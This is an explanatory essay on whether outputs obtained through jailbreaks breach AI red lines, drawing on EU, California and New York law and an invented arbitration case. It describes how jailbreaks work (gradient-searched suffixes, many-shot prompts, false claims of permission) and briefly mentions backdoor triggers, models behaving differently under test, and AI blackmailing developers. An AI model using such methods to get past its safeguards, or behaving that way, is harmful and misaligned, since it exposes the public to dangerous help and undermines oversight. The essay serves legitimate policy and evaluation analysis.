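# Whether outputs obtained with optimized adversarial inputs count as breaches of an AI red line

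## What a red line is and how a forbidden output can be obtained

In AI governance, a red line is a rule that forbids an AI behavior, capability or use whatever its benefits. A ban on helping anyone build a chemical weapon is the standard example. Most AI models open to the public refuse when a user asks for such help in plain words, but people who work at it can often find an input, called a jailbreak, that gets the same model to answer. A jailbreak may be ordinary sentences, a string of gibberish produced by a computer search, or a prompt containing hundreds of staged conversations. If someone presents the model's answer as proof that a particular developer, system or user breached the red line, the adjudicator (the person or body that decides) must settle whether an answer obtained this way counts.

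### Red lines in late 2026

The idea of a red line comes from arms control and the law of war. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which all rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition, not just management. The paper dates the effort to set red lines for AI to a 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 developers signed a set of safety commitments.

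The most prominent campaign for such rules is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil-society organizations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched in September 2025. Its organizers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviors "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", and asked governments to agree on a set by the end of 2026. They want to build on the Seoul commitments, in which developers pledged to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Jailbreaks are relevant to that last condition because they are evidence of how well a risk has been mitigated.

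The organizers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six domains came up at every one: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of human control over AI, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. They call this "potential convergence". "Potential" is apt because the participants had come to discuss red lines, and no state bound itself by sending someone. The organizers' list of governments represented includes Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. The campaign also does not endorse particular wordings. One of its sample red lines would prohibit deploying AI systems "that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", but doesn't specify whether this includes systems that do so only under adversarial attack.

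Such a line is also hard to draft clearly. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors distinguish unacceptable uses, which people must not make of AI, from unacceptable behaviors, which an AI system must not engage in even when a user asks. They want a red line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. They say a ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is not clear enough, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. For example, a page of chemistry that a professor would find trivial might save a novice months of work.

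National law offers few models for an AI red line. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI rules of nineteen states and the European Union as they stood on July 30, 2026, and identifies 127 prohibitions. Of these, 90 target a use, 24 target a capability (what a system can do, whoever uses it) and 13 target a harmful outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. Only one of the 127 concerns CBRN weapons, and none sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. More than half don't specify who would detect a breach.

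Schwab and colleagues' counts exclude the United States and China, along with everything in defense and national security, where rules on weapons are most likely to sit. They also exclude criminal law that never mentions AI, so the single CBRN entry does not mean that nineteen jurisdictions tolerate help with nerve agents. But it does mean that an adjudicator hearing an accusation about weapons help will find few AI rules to reason from and no agreed figure for how much help is too much.

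Governments have not filled the gap through diplomacy and look set to miss the campaign's deadline. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines and described AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers as "too powerful". Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, notes that developers have reported blackmail-like behavior in their published evaluations, so even this example raises the question of what a test result proves. Later that month the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most advanced models. At the meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift toward "global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

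In November, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, for a draft that would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Talks that month on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's six domains, ended in an agreement to keep talking for two more years (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Also in November, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that effective cooperation means agreeing on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Without such methods, states have no shared procedure for deciding what a given jailbreak proves.

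### How a model refuses, and how a search gets past the refusal

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 or more. The software builds a reply by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the calculation again.

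A model trained on a large part of the public internet may have learned dangerous material. Developers respond with refusal training. They give the model harmful requests and reward refusals, which adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) until it is far more likely to refuse than to comply. This does not reliably erase what the model learned before. The model still has a very low probability of complying, and an attacker tries to find an input that raises that probability. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add other safeguards, such as filtering inputs and outputs and banning users who misuse the model.

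An attacker's method depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, like a customer using a hosted model. With white-box access, they have the model's weights, as anyone can once a developer publishes them, and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient lists, for each number in a calculation, how much the result would change if that number rose slightly. Developers train a model by using gradients to adjust its weights while the text stays fixed. An attacker can use gradients to change the text instead, leaving the weights as they are.

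Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, did so with a method called greedy coordinate gradient search. The method adds a short run of tokens, the suffix, to the end of a harmful request and then improves that suffix by trial. To measure improvement it uses a short agreeing opening, the sort of phrase with which a helpful reply begins. Write *x* for the request, *s* for the suffix and *y* for the agreeing opening. The search tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

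*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) is the probability that the model's reply starts with *y*. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in *y*, each given the ones before it. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose *y* is a five-token opening that agrees to the request, and the model is likely to refuse. The first token might have a probability of 0.0001 and the other four 0.8 each, which gives about 0.00004 for the whole opening and a loss of about 10. If the suffix raises the first token's probability to 0.8 as well, the opening has a probability of about 0.33 and a loss of about 1.1. Nearly all of the original loss in this example comes from the first token, so the suffix mainly has to make that token more likely.

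With 20 positions and 100,000 possible tokens for each, there are 10^100 possible suffixes, far too many to try. Even changing a single position in the current suffix gives about two million options. The gradient narrows the search by roughly estimating, for every position at once, which swaps would lower the loss. The estimate is rough because gradients describe the effect of small changes, and a token cannot change by a small amount. So the program samples from the promising swaps, runs the model on each to get the true loss, keeps the best one and repeats. The method is "greedy" because it keeps the best swap in each round without planning ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

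The loss does not reward readable text, so an optimized suffix is usually gibberish. It also covers only the opening of the reply. The model's continuation may be detailed, vague or wrong, so a low loss does not show that anyone received usable help. An attacker can add up the losses for many requests and search for one suffix that works on all of them, but that suffix may still fail on other requests. A fair test therefore uses held-out requests, which were not part of the search. The attack success rate is the share of held-out requests that the model complies with. Zou and colleagues also found that suffixes built on open-weight models sometimes worked on hosted ones, an effect known as transfer.

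Other jailbreaks need no gradients. A many-shot prompt fills the input with staged dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and relies on the model's tendency to continue a pattern. A plain-language jailbreak may be just a false statement that the user has permission. Both require only black-box access.

### Three answers

An adjudicator could take the strict view that every forbidden output obtained in one of these ways counts as a breach. A red line is absolute, and working instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous whether the user asked politely or pasted in gibberish. People who want such instructions will keep trying after the first refusal, so a safeguard that blocks only polite requests won't stop them. But if a long enough search can get something forbidden out of almost any capable model, then almost every developer is in breach, and a finding of breach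 no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. Someone who holds the strict view can coherently accept this and conclude that nobody should release such models, though few states would sign a rule that they knew would have that effect.

On the opposite view, outputs that someone had to coax out of a model never count as breaches. The attacker chose the input because it produced the output, so the output reflects the attacker's effort more than how the model tends to behave on ordinary inputs. This view protects developers from accusations that a hostile state could manufacture with enough computing time. But it exempts them when a determined user has bad intentions, which is the case a weapons rule has most reason to cover. It also requires a boundary between coaxing and ordinary prompting, which nobody has drawn convincingly because every prompt shapes the reply to some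 degree. If a false claim of permission counts as coaxing, a true one presumably does not, even though the model may receive exactly the same words.

The remaining answer is that whether such an output counts as a breach depends on the rule and the attack. A rule may forbid a capability, a use or an outcome, as the counts by Schwab and colleagues show, so the same output can be strong evidence under one wording and irrelevant under another. Attacks also vary in the resources they require, who can carry them out and how much they differ from what an ordinary user would type. This answer fits existing rules best, but it gives the adjudicator discretion. A red line is supposed to be simple enough that nobody can argue about it, and weighing several factors gives both sides plenty to dispute. The adjudicator therefore has to follow steps that each side can check.

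### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. State A accuses a laboratory in State B of crossing a red line that forbids AI from giving substantial help with weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory runs the accused model on its own servers and has never published its weights, but it publishes the weights of a smaller, related model. State A submits three jailbreaks as exhibits, together with the results on 100 held-out requests for forbidden help.

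| Input | Description | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | The request with nothing added | 0 |
| Exhibit A | An optimized suffix of 20 tokens, found on the open-weight relative | 6 |
| Exhibit B | A many-shot prompt with 256 staged examples | 41 |
| Exhibit C | A plain-language claim that the user has permission | 12 |

Under the strict answer, a single success is enough to establish a breach, and State A has 59. If coaxed outputs never count, the laboratory is cleared, because the bare requests failed every time.

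An adjudicator who answers "it depends" cannot decide from the success rates alone. Exhibit B has by far the highest rate, but somebody first had to write or generate 256 compliant dialogues. Exhibit C works less than a third as often, but anyone who can type a sentence can use it. Exhibit A has the lowest rate, and its suffix came from a search on a different model, which the laboratory will say is not the one being judged. State A can reply that the laboratory published that model itself, and that copying a suffix takes no effort once it exists. Both sides will also have to account for the fact that the table counts a success whenever the model complied, even though a reply can comply without giving the substantial help that the red line forbids.

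## Reading what the red line forbids

Before deciding whether a jailbreak proves a breach, an adjudicator has to know what the red line forbids. Schwab and colleagues' division into uses, capabilities and outcomes is too coarse for jailbreak evidence, because two rules against the same danger can give the same output opposite significance. A red line on chemical weapons could take any of five forms:

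| What the line forbids | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| A capability | No developer may release a model that is able to give a novice substantial help with a chemical weapon. |
| A tendency | No developer may release a model that offers such help in ordinary use. |
| A lack of safeguards | No developer may release a model without adequate measures to keep it from giving such help. |
| An output | No model open to the public may give such help. |
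| A harmful use | No one may use a model to obtain such help. |

### Lines on capabilities and tendencies

Refusals don't matter under a capability line, because a model that has learned how to make a nerve agent but refuses to explain it has the same capability as one that explains it to everybody. The adjudicator should therefore accept almost any elicitation, meaning a tester's deliberate effort to bring out what a model can do, including an optimized suffix. A suffix of twenty gibberish tokens is too short to contain a synthesis route, so a correct route in the reply must have come from the model.

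An adjudicator applying a capability line should, however, exclude outputs when the elicitation itself supplied the knowledge. Suppose a tester collects a million replies, nearly all of them wrong, and a chemist picks out the one that would work. The chemist already needed the knowledge to recognize it, and a novice with all million replies would be little better off. The same exception applies if the tester first trains the model further on weapons manuals, because the test then brings out knowledge that the tester put in.

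Failed elicitation is much weaker evidence than successful elicitation. In the invented case, the bare requests failed 100 times out of 100, but the adjudicator can infer very little about capability from this, since the model may have refused to do things it could have done. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to testing their most capable models with elicitation that at least matches what realistic misusers could manage. If a realistic misuser could run a suffix search on the laboratory's related open-weight model, a laboratory that tested only bare requests has not met that standard. The standard is a minimum, so it is no reason to dismiss a stronger attack when the question is what the model can do.

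A tendency line concerns what a model tends to do on ordinary inputs. If a search finds a suffix that makes the model comply, that shows such suffixes exist, but it is almost no evidence of how the model usually behaves. If only one in 10^50 of the 10^100 possible suffixes worked, there would still be 10^50 to find, yet an ordinary user would never hit on one by chance.

A strange input can matter under a tendency line if it activates a hidden trigger. A saboteur on the developer's staff could train a model to behave well until a secret phrase appears, and from then on to damage its user's work. An ordinary sample of conversations would miss this, while a search over inputs might find it. The phrase is as rare as any adversarial suffix, but the saboteur deliberately trained the behavior into the model. So before dismissing a strange input under a tendency line, the adjudicator should ask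 why it works, and may need the developer's training records to find out. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test raises a related difficulty because the tester has to create a setting that looks real, though this is still very different from searching for words that force a particular result.

California's legislature drew a similar boundary in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

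This exclusion makes sense for a reporting duty. Without it, a developer that tested hard for deception would have to file more reports than one that never tested for it, which would give it a reason to stop testing. But the exclusion depends on the evaluation's purpose, not on how much pressure the testers applied. If they designed the evaluation to elicit deception, an incident in which the model deceives its developer falls outside the definition even if the prompt was very mild, while the same conduct during a routine coding test can fall inside it. An adjudicator who applied the clause to a red line on deception would therefore also exclude deception that such evaluations elicited with little pressure.

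The other incidents on California's list all involve actual harm. State A's exhibits would not count as critical safety incidents there, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The laboratory can use that argument to dispute that the help was "substantial", so State A would do well to prepare for it.

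New York's RAISE Act started out closer to a red line. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying an advanced model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the outcome of a case under that rule might have depended on a jailbreak's success rate. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and made the act similar to California's, though developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Both acts now mostly require developers to publish and report, so whether a developer has violated either one doesn't settle whether it has crossed one of the five red lines above.

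### Lines on safeguards, outputs and uses

If a red line forbids a lack of safeguards, a jailbreak is direct evidence of a breach, because safeguards exist to resist people who try to get around them, but it is not proof. Suppose a hostile state spent a year and a fortune in computing time to get one answer out of a model that had resisted every cheaper attack. The output would show that the safeguards failed once, but most people would still call them adequate. Conversely, a developer that releases a model with no safeguards is in breach even if nobody has yet asked it for anything dangerous. The adjudicator is therefore judging the developer's precautions, and a forbidden output is evidence about them.

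Read literally, a red line that forbids certain outputs supports the strict view that a model breaches it by giving the forbidden help, however the user phrased the request. But a user can paste a recipe for a nerve agent into a chatbot and ask for a Spanish translation. The reply contains a complete recipe, which the rule appears to forbid, although a user who can already read the original learns no chemistry from it. If the adjudicator calls this a breach, anyone with a recipe can put any developer in breach. If not, the adjudicator has accepted that the user's input matters, and has to examine the inputs behind the other exhibits too.

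A red line on harmful use restricts what people do with a model. State A's exhibits show that its own testers obtained forbidden help, so a literal reading would put State A, not the laboratory, in breach. The exhibits become relevant if logs show that somebody else entered the same text. An optimized 20-token suffix would then be strong evidence of that user's intent, because such a string never occurs in ordinary use, although the same fact makes it doubtful evidence of the model's tendencies. The plain-language claim of permission would be weaker evidence of intent, because some people who claim permission have it.

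The red line in the invented case forbids AI from giving substantial help. State A will read this as a ban on outputs, and the wording supports that reading. The laboratory will answer that an absolute ban on outputs would put every developer in breach, so the drafters must have meant to forbid models that tend to help or that lack safeguards. Negotiating records might settle the matter. If they don't, the adjudicator should choose a reading before looking at the success rates, so that the rates don't influence the choice.

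### The EU ban on sexual images made without consent

Few red lines are detailed enough to show which of these readings the drafters intended. One exception is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act that began to apply on December 2, 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

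*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) says Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, caused the largest wave of public attention early in 2026, when its users generated countless sexualized images of real people, including children. Governments agreed more on the aim than on the timing. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects member states' views, Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Finland opposed adding prohibitions that might delay the wider reform of the AI Act.

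The legislators dealt with unintended consequences in paragraph 1a, which limits who can be in breach. A provider, roughly the company that puts a system on the market, is in breach if the system's intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material. Otherwise, the provider can still be in breach if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that arises "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer, who uses the system, is in breach only when using it for the purpose of producing such material.

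The ban therefore combines a red line on safeguards with one on harmful use. It is not a red line on capability, since Recital 12, part of the preamble that explains the law, leaves providers free to develop the technical capability to generate images. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reads the ban as covering not only purpose-built "nudifier" apps but also general-purpose generators whose providers fail to put reasonable safeguards in place.

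Users of purpose-built nudifier apps don't need a jailbreak. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The investigators tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated image to avoid undressing a real person without consent. None rejected the image because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

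These results are strong evidence of what the sites are for, but the ban covers none of the six images, because it protects only identifiable people. The sites mostly rely on users ticking a box to confirm that the person in the photo has consented. A test with an invented person cannot show whether a site would stop a user who ticked the box falsely. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full visibility into how the sites process photos or a legal safe harbor for tests with real images that people donate. A donated image would at least show whether a site checks the claim of consent at all.

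### Applying the EU conditions to the exhibits

The EU ban does not cover weapons, so State A cannot invoke it. But if the drafters of the red line in the invented case had copied the conditions for a provider whose system has no forbidden purpose, the adjudicator would have to apply each condition to the suffix (Exhibit A), the many-shot prompt (Exhibit B), the false claim of permission (Exhibit C) and the bare request.

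Foreseeability depends on how precisely one describes the attack. The laboratory will say that nobody could have foreseen this particular string of gibberish. State A will reply that a search for such strings was foreseeable, since Zou and colleagues published a method in 2023. The AI Act supports State A. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. Recital 12 extends the provider's duty to "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" of its safeguards. A provider can foresee a method of circumvention but hardly ever the exact words, so the duty would cover almost nothing if the exact words had to be foreseeable.

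Exhibit B passes the same test if its method was public when the laboratory released the model. Exhibit C passes easily, because lying about permission is among the first things a person would try. Attacks also become more foreseeable as they become widely known. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), researchers at the security company Mindgard found that a ChatGPT jailbreak also worked on Grok. The prompt was simple and never explicitly requested sexual or violent content. Once such an attack on one company's product is public, a competitor can hardly call it unforeseeable.

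The outcome must also be "reproducible", but the regulation neither defines this word nor sets a success rate. The bare request had no successes, so it fails this condition. Exhibit B succeeded on 41 of 100 held-out requests, which would satisfy almost any reading of the word.

Exhibit A is harder because its 6 successes could have two explanations. The suffix may work every time on 6 of the requests and never on the other 94, which would make the outcome perfectly reproducible for those 6. Or each request may have a 6% chance of success on each attempt. If attempts are independent, a user who tries one request 50 times then has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94^50). State A has an argument in either case, but it needs repeated trials to know which one to make.

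The condition about "significant technical modification" helps the laboratory less than it might seem. The phrase most naturally refers to changes to the system, such as retraining a model to stop refusing or removing its filters. A suffix changes only the input, as do a many-shot prompt and a false claim of permission. The laboratory could argue that a gradient search is a significant technical operation, which is true, but the search leaves the model at issue unchanged. However, the regulation does not define the phrase, so a court could give it a wider meaning.

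Köver explains that anyone who deliberately alters an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes liable for the result as a new system. Mantzarlis found that at least two nudifier sites send photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a site had retrained the model to undress people, the site would be responsible for the altered system. If it had only added a cleverly worded prompt to an unaltered model, the site would still be in breach because of its purpose, but the model's original provider could not cite a modification in its defense, so the adjudicator would have to examine that provider's safeguards.

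Most disputes about jailbreaks would probably be about whether the safeguards were good enough. Paragraph 1a requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the forbidden output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct any observed or reported misuse. Recital 12 gives refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection systems as examples. It also softens "reliably" by treating safeguards as adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output.

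Under that wording, a single successful jailbreak does not make safeguards inadequate. But the recital joins its two requirements with "and", so it is not enough for a provider to show that its rivals' models are equally easy to jailbreak. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the provider should have test results to show, although the regulation does not expressly place the burden of proof on the provider.

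Exhibit B's success rate is hard to reconcile with any ordinary sense of reliable prevention. Exhibit C succeeds less often but may embarrass the laboratory more because it is so easy to use. Exhibit A leaves the most room for argument. State A could strengthen it by comparing the accused model with its competitors. But State A found the suffix on the laboratory's own open-weight relative of the accused model, so it would have to search equally hard for a separate suffix for each competitor. The comparison would be unnecessary if the regulation set an acceptable failure rate, but it does not.

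The duty to correct misuse also makes the laboratory's conduct after a report relevant. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that Mindgard showed ChatGPT could produce nude images of real people by swapping in their faces. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the researchers said an alternative approach still worked and showed the BBC a new image made that way. The regulation sets no deadline for a fix and leaves unclear whether blocking one method is enough when a close variant still works. Under copied conditions, the adjudicator would want to know when State A first told the laboratory about each exhibit and what the laboratory did next.

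Some models are also easier to fix than others. The laboratory can add a filter to the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of the related open-weight model. Recital 12 allows for this difference by making the corrective measures depend on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

Recital 12 treats circumventing safeguards to make the forbidden material as a prohibited use, but exempts accidental generation. A user who enters a jailbreak suffix could therefore be in breach even if the provider, having adequate safeguards, is not. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would be liable under other laws instead.

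Testers need protection too, since they set out to produce what the law forbids. Recital 13 protects red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, when the aim is to assess whether the system complies with the ban. But it covers only child sexual abuse material and depends on a defense under national law. The regulation has no matching passage for intimate images of adults, though a tester could argue that the purpose was assessment, or could work with a consenting volunteer. If State A's red line had a use clause like the EU's and no exception for testing, the laboratory could accuse State A of breaching it by collecting the evidence.

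Official guidance may settle some of these points. On December 2 the European Commission published draft guidelines on the new prohibitions, open for comment until January 8, 2027. Its existing guidelines on the AI Act's other prohibited practices are non-binding, and the Commission leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Until that court rules, the Commission's AI Office and the member states' authorities will enforce the ban, and they could disagree on whether six successes in a hundred make an outcome "reproducible".

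### Whether good safeguards should excuse a jailbreak

Before legislators settled the wording, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued in *Addition to the AI Act* that providers with proper safeguards should not be liable for jailbreaks. Their policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organization, supported the ban. But they consider it virtually impossible to guarantee that nobody will get around a safeguard, and point out that users trade new methods in online forums. They argue that a provider liable for every conceivable use of its product could never be sure of complying. They would therefore hold only providers without adequate safeguards liable, and would not ban systems whose safeguards people can bypass "only with considerable effort".

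Another concern is the effect on open-source developers, who have the least control over their models after release. Köver reports AlgorithmWatch's concern that excessive liability would paralyze free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse and ban accounts, but a small team that publishes its weights can do neither. If every jailbreak counted as a breach, the team's safest course would be to publish nothing.

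A blanket exemption for jailbreaks would excuse weak safeguards. A provider could install a filter that blocks only the word "nude", then blame users who type "without clothes" for jailbreaking the system. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann propose a narrower exemption. They want safeguards to be as stringent as possible, providers to test and improve them continuously, and users to have a way to report weaknesses. A provider that took no corrective action after misuse would lose its protection.

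Those conditions answer most of the objection, but they also require jailbreaks to remain admissible as evidence, because an adjudicator cannot judge whether safeguards are adequate without knowing how well they withstand jailbreaks. The AlgorithmWatch position works if it means that a jailbreak alone does not establish liability. If it meant that an adjudicator must disregard jailbreaks, the provider with the one-word filter would escape liability.

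The result of AlgorithmWatch's "considerable effort" test also depends on whose effort the adjudicator counts, since copying a suffix takes no effort once someone has found it. The EU legislators' test, whether the outcome requires significant technical modification, avoids that problem and would be stricter on laboratories for some attacks. Exhibit A, for example, took considerable effort to find but involved no modification of the accused model. AlgorithmWatch's test might excuse the laboratory, while under the EU wording the laboratory would still have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

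## Reproducing the output and separating the model's part from the input's

However the adjudicator reads the red line, State A has to show that the accused model produced the forbidden text. It also has to show how much of the help came from the model, because a person who already has a recipe can get a model to repeat it. To judge both, the adjudicator needs a record detailed enough for somebody else to rerun the test.

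### The evidence record

State A should hand over at least the following for each exhibit:

| Item | Why the adjudicator needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version and date of the test | Developers change hosted models, so an input that fails today may have worked last month. |
| Route of access and active safeguards | A filter may cover a company's app but not its interface for programmers. |
| The complete input | Standing instructions placed before the user's message can change the reply. |
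| Search method and target text | The target text reveals whether the searcher already had the answer. |
| Computing time and number of inputs tried | A control test has to use the same effort. |
| Attempts per request, and the rule for choosing among replies | More attempts mean more chances to succeed. |
| Sampling settings | The same input can produce a refusal under one setting and help under another. |
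| Every reply, including the failures | Selected successes say nothing about the success rate. |

The most important sampling setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give nearly the same reply every time. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks less probable tokens, so a model that refuses once may comply on the next attempt.

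Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured this effect on Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. They sent it 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak, and in their main comparison none succeeded. Then they collected 100 replies to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models at home. A grader that looked for useful content found at least one success for half of the requests. The true figure may be lower, because some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, and the grader had 100 chances to make a mistake on each request.

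If State A tried each request once without the exhibits but up to 50 times with them, the comparison would exaggerate how much the exhibits contributed.

Unequal numbers of attempts can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues found that on another model, Vicuna, repeatedly rewriting a request beat wrapping it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points, but rewriting could generate up to 25 replies per request and the story only one. When both had at most five, the story led by 50 points. This change also cut the number of separate rewriting searches, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on results that aren't comparable, like the first ones here. State A therefore can't call the accused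 model weaker than a competitor's unless it used the same number of attempts, settings and grading for both.

The record is dangerous because it contains working jailbreaks and perhaps working instructions for a weapon. State A can give it to the adjudicator under seal and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files. If anybody altered the files, they would no longer match the hash. The laboratory should preserve a copy of the model as it was on the test date. Otherwise it could patch the model, rerun the exhibits and truthfully report that they don't work.

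With a preserved copy, the adjudicator can also run each request 20 times with Exhibit A's suffix to find out whether the suffix works reliably on six requests or occasionally on any of them. If it works reliably on six, the same six will succeed every time. Otherwise, about 120 successes will be scattered across the whole set.

### Held-out requests, neutral filler and margins of error

A long enough search will very likely succeed on the request it was run on, so that success reflects the search more than the model. State A's held-out requests avoid this problem only if State A chose its suffix before testing it on them.

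Suppose State A had made 1,000 suffixes, each with a true success rate of 1%, then tried them all on the same 100 requests and reported the best. If the suffixes succeed or fail independently, there is about a 41% chance that at least one would work on six or more requests, as Exhibit A did. State A should instead choose the suffix on one set of requests and test it once on another.

Testing an input on held-out requests can show that it works on more than one request, but not that its wording matters. Any extra text might weaken the model's refusals a little. To check, the adjudicator can replace each exhibit with neutral filler of the same length, keeping the settings and number of attempts the same. The filler would be 20 random tokens for Exhibit A, 256 harmless dialogues for Exhibit B, and an irrelevant sentence for Exhibit C. If random tokens also succeeded on about six requests, State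 A's search would have added nothing. That result would still be bad for the laboratory, because a user could then get past the refusals by accident.

Most of the successes credited to an optimized input can also occur without it. When Nguyen and colleagues tested optimized suffixes on Vicuna, the grader for useful content counted 34% of requests as successes with the suffixes and 24% with nothing added.

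Even a well-run test on 100 requests leaves a margin of error. A common way to express it is the Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that fit the observed one. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of requests and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For Exhibit A, *p* is 0.06 and *n* is 100, which gives (0.0792 ± 0.0504) / 1.0384, or 2.8% to 12.5%. The full results are:

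| Input | Successes out of 100 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 0 | 0–3.7% |
| Exhibit A (optimized suffix) | 6 | 2.8–12.5% |
| Exhibit B (many-shot prompt) | 41 | 31.9–50.8% |
| Exhibit C (claim of permission) | 12 | 7.0–19.8% |

Because all 100 bare requests failed, the simplest textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give a range from zero to zero, which would rule out the model ever complying. The Wilson interval includes true rates of up to 3.7%.

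Exhibit A's suffix probably made a difference, although the laboratory may argue otherwise because Exhibit A's interval overlaps with that of the bare requests. Both tests used the same 100 requests, so the adjudicator can compare them one by one. Six requests succeeded with the suffix and failed without it, and none did the opposite. If the suffix made no difference, each of those six would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Only the filler test can show whether the suffix's particular tokens mattered. Comparing Exhibit C with Exhibit A also requires knowing which requests each succeeded on, which is a reason for State A to report its results request by request.

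The intervals account only for chance variation. They are valid only if the 100 requests fairly represent forbidden requests in general and State A counted the successes correctly.

### Replies that comply without helping

Researchers who test jailbreaks may collect thousands of replies, so they usually grade them with software. The crudest graders search each reply for common refusal phrases and count a success if they find none. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that this method counts replies that agree to help but then don't as successes. They tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had reportedly worked on 43% of them with GPT-4. The original paper's example appeared to show the start of bomb-making instructions, but the full replies contained nothing a bomb-maker could use.

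Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a language model rate each reply and combines the ratings:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that agrees to help but offers nothing specific or convincing therefore scores 0, the same as a refusal. Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Searching for refusal phrases overrated the replies by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.012. But a convincing reply can still be incorrect, so a fluent synthesis route with the wrong reagent could score highly despite being useless.

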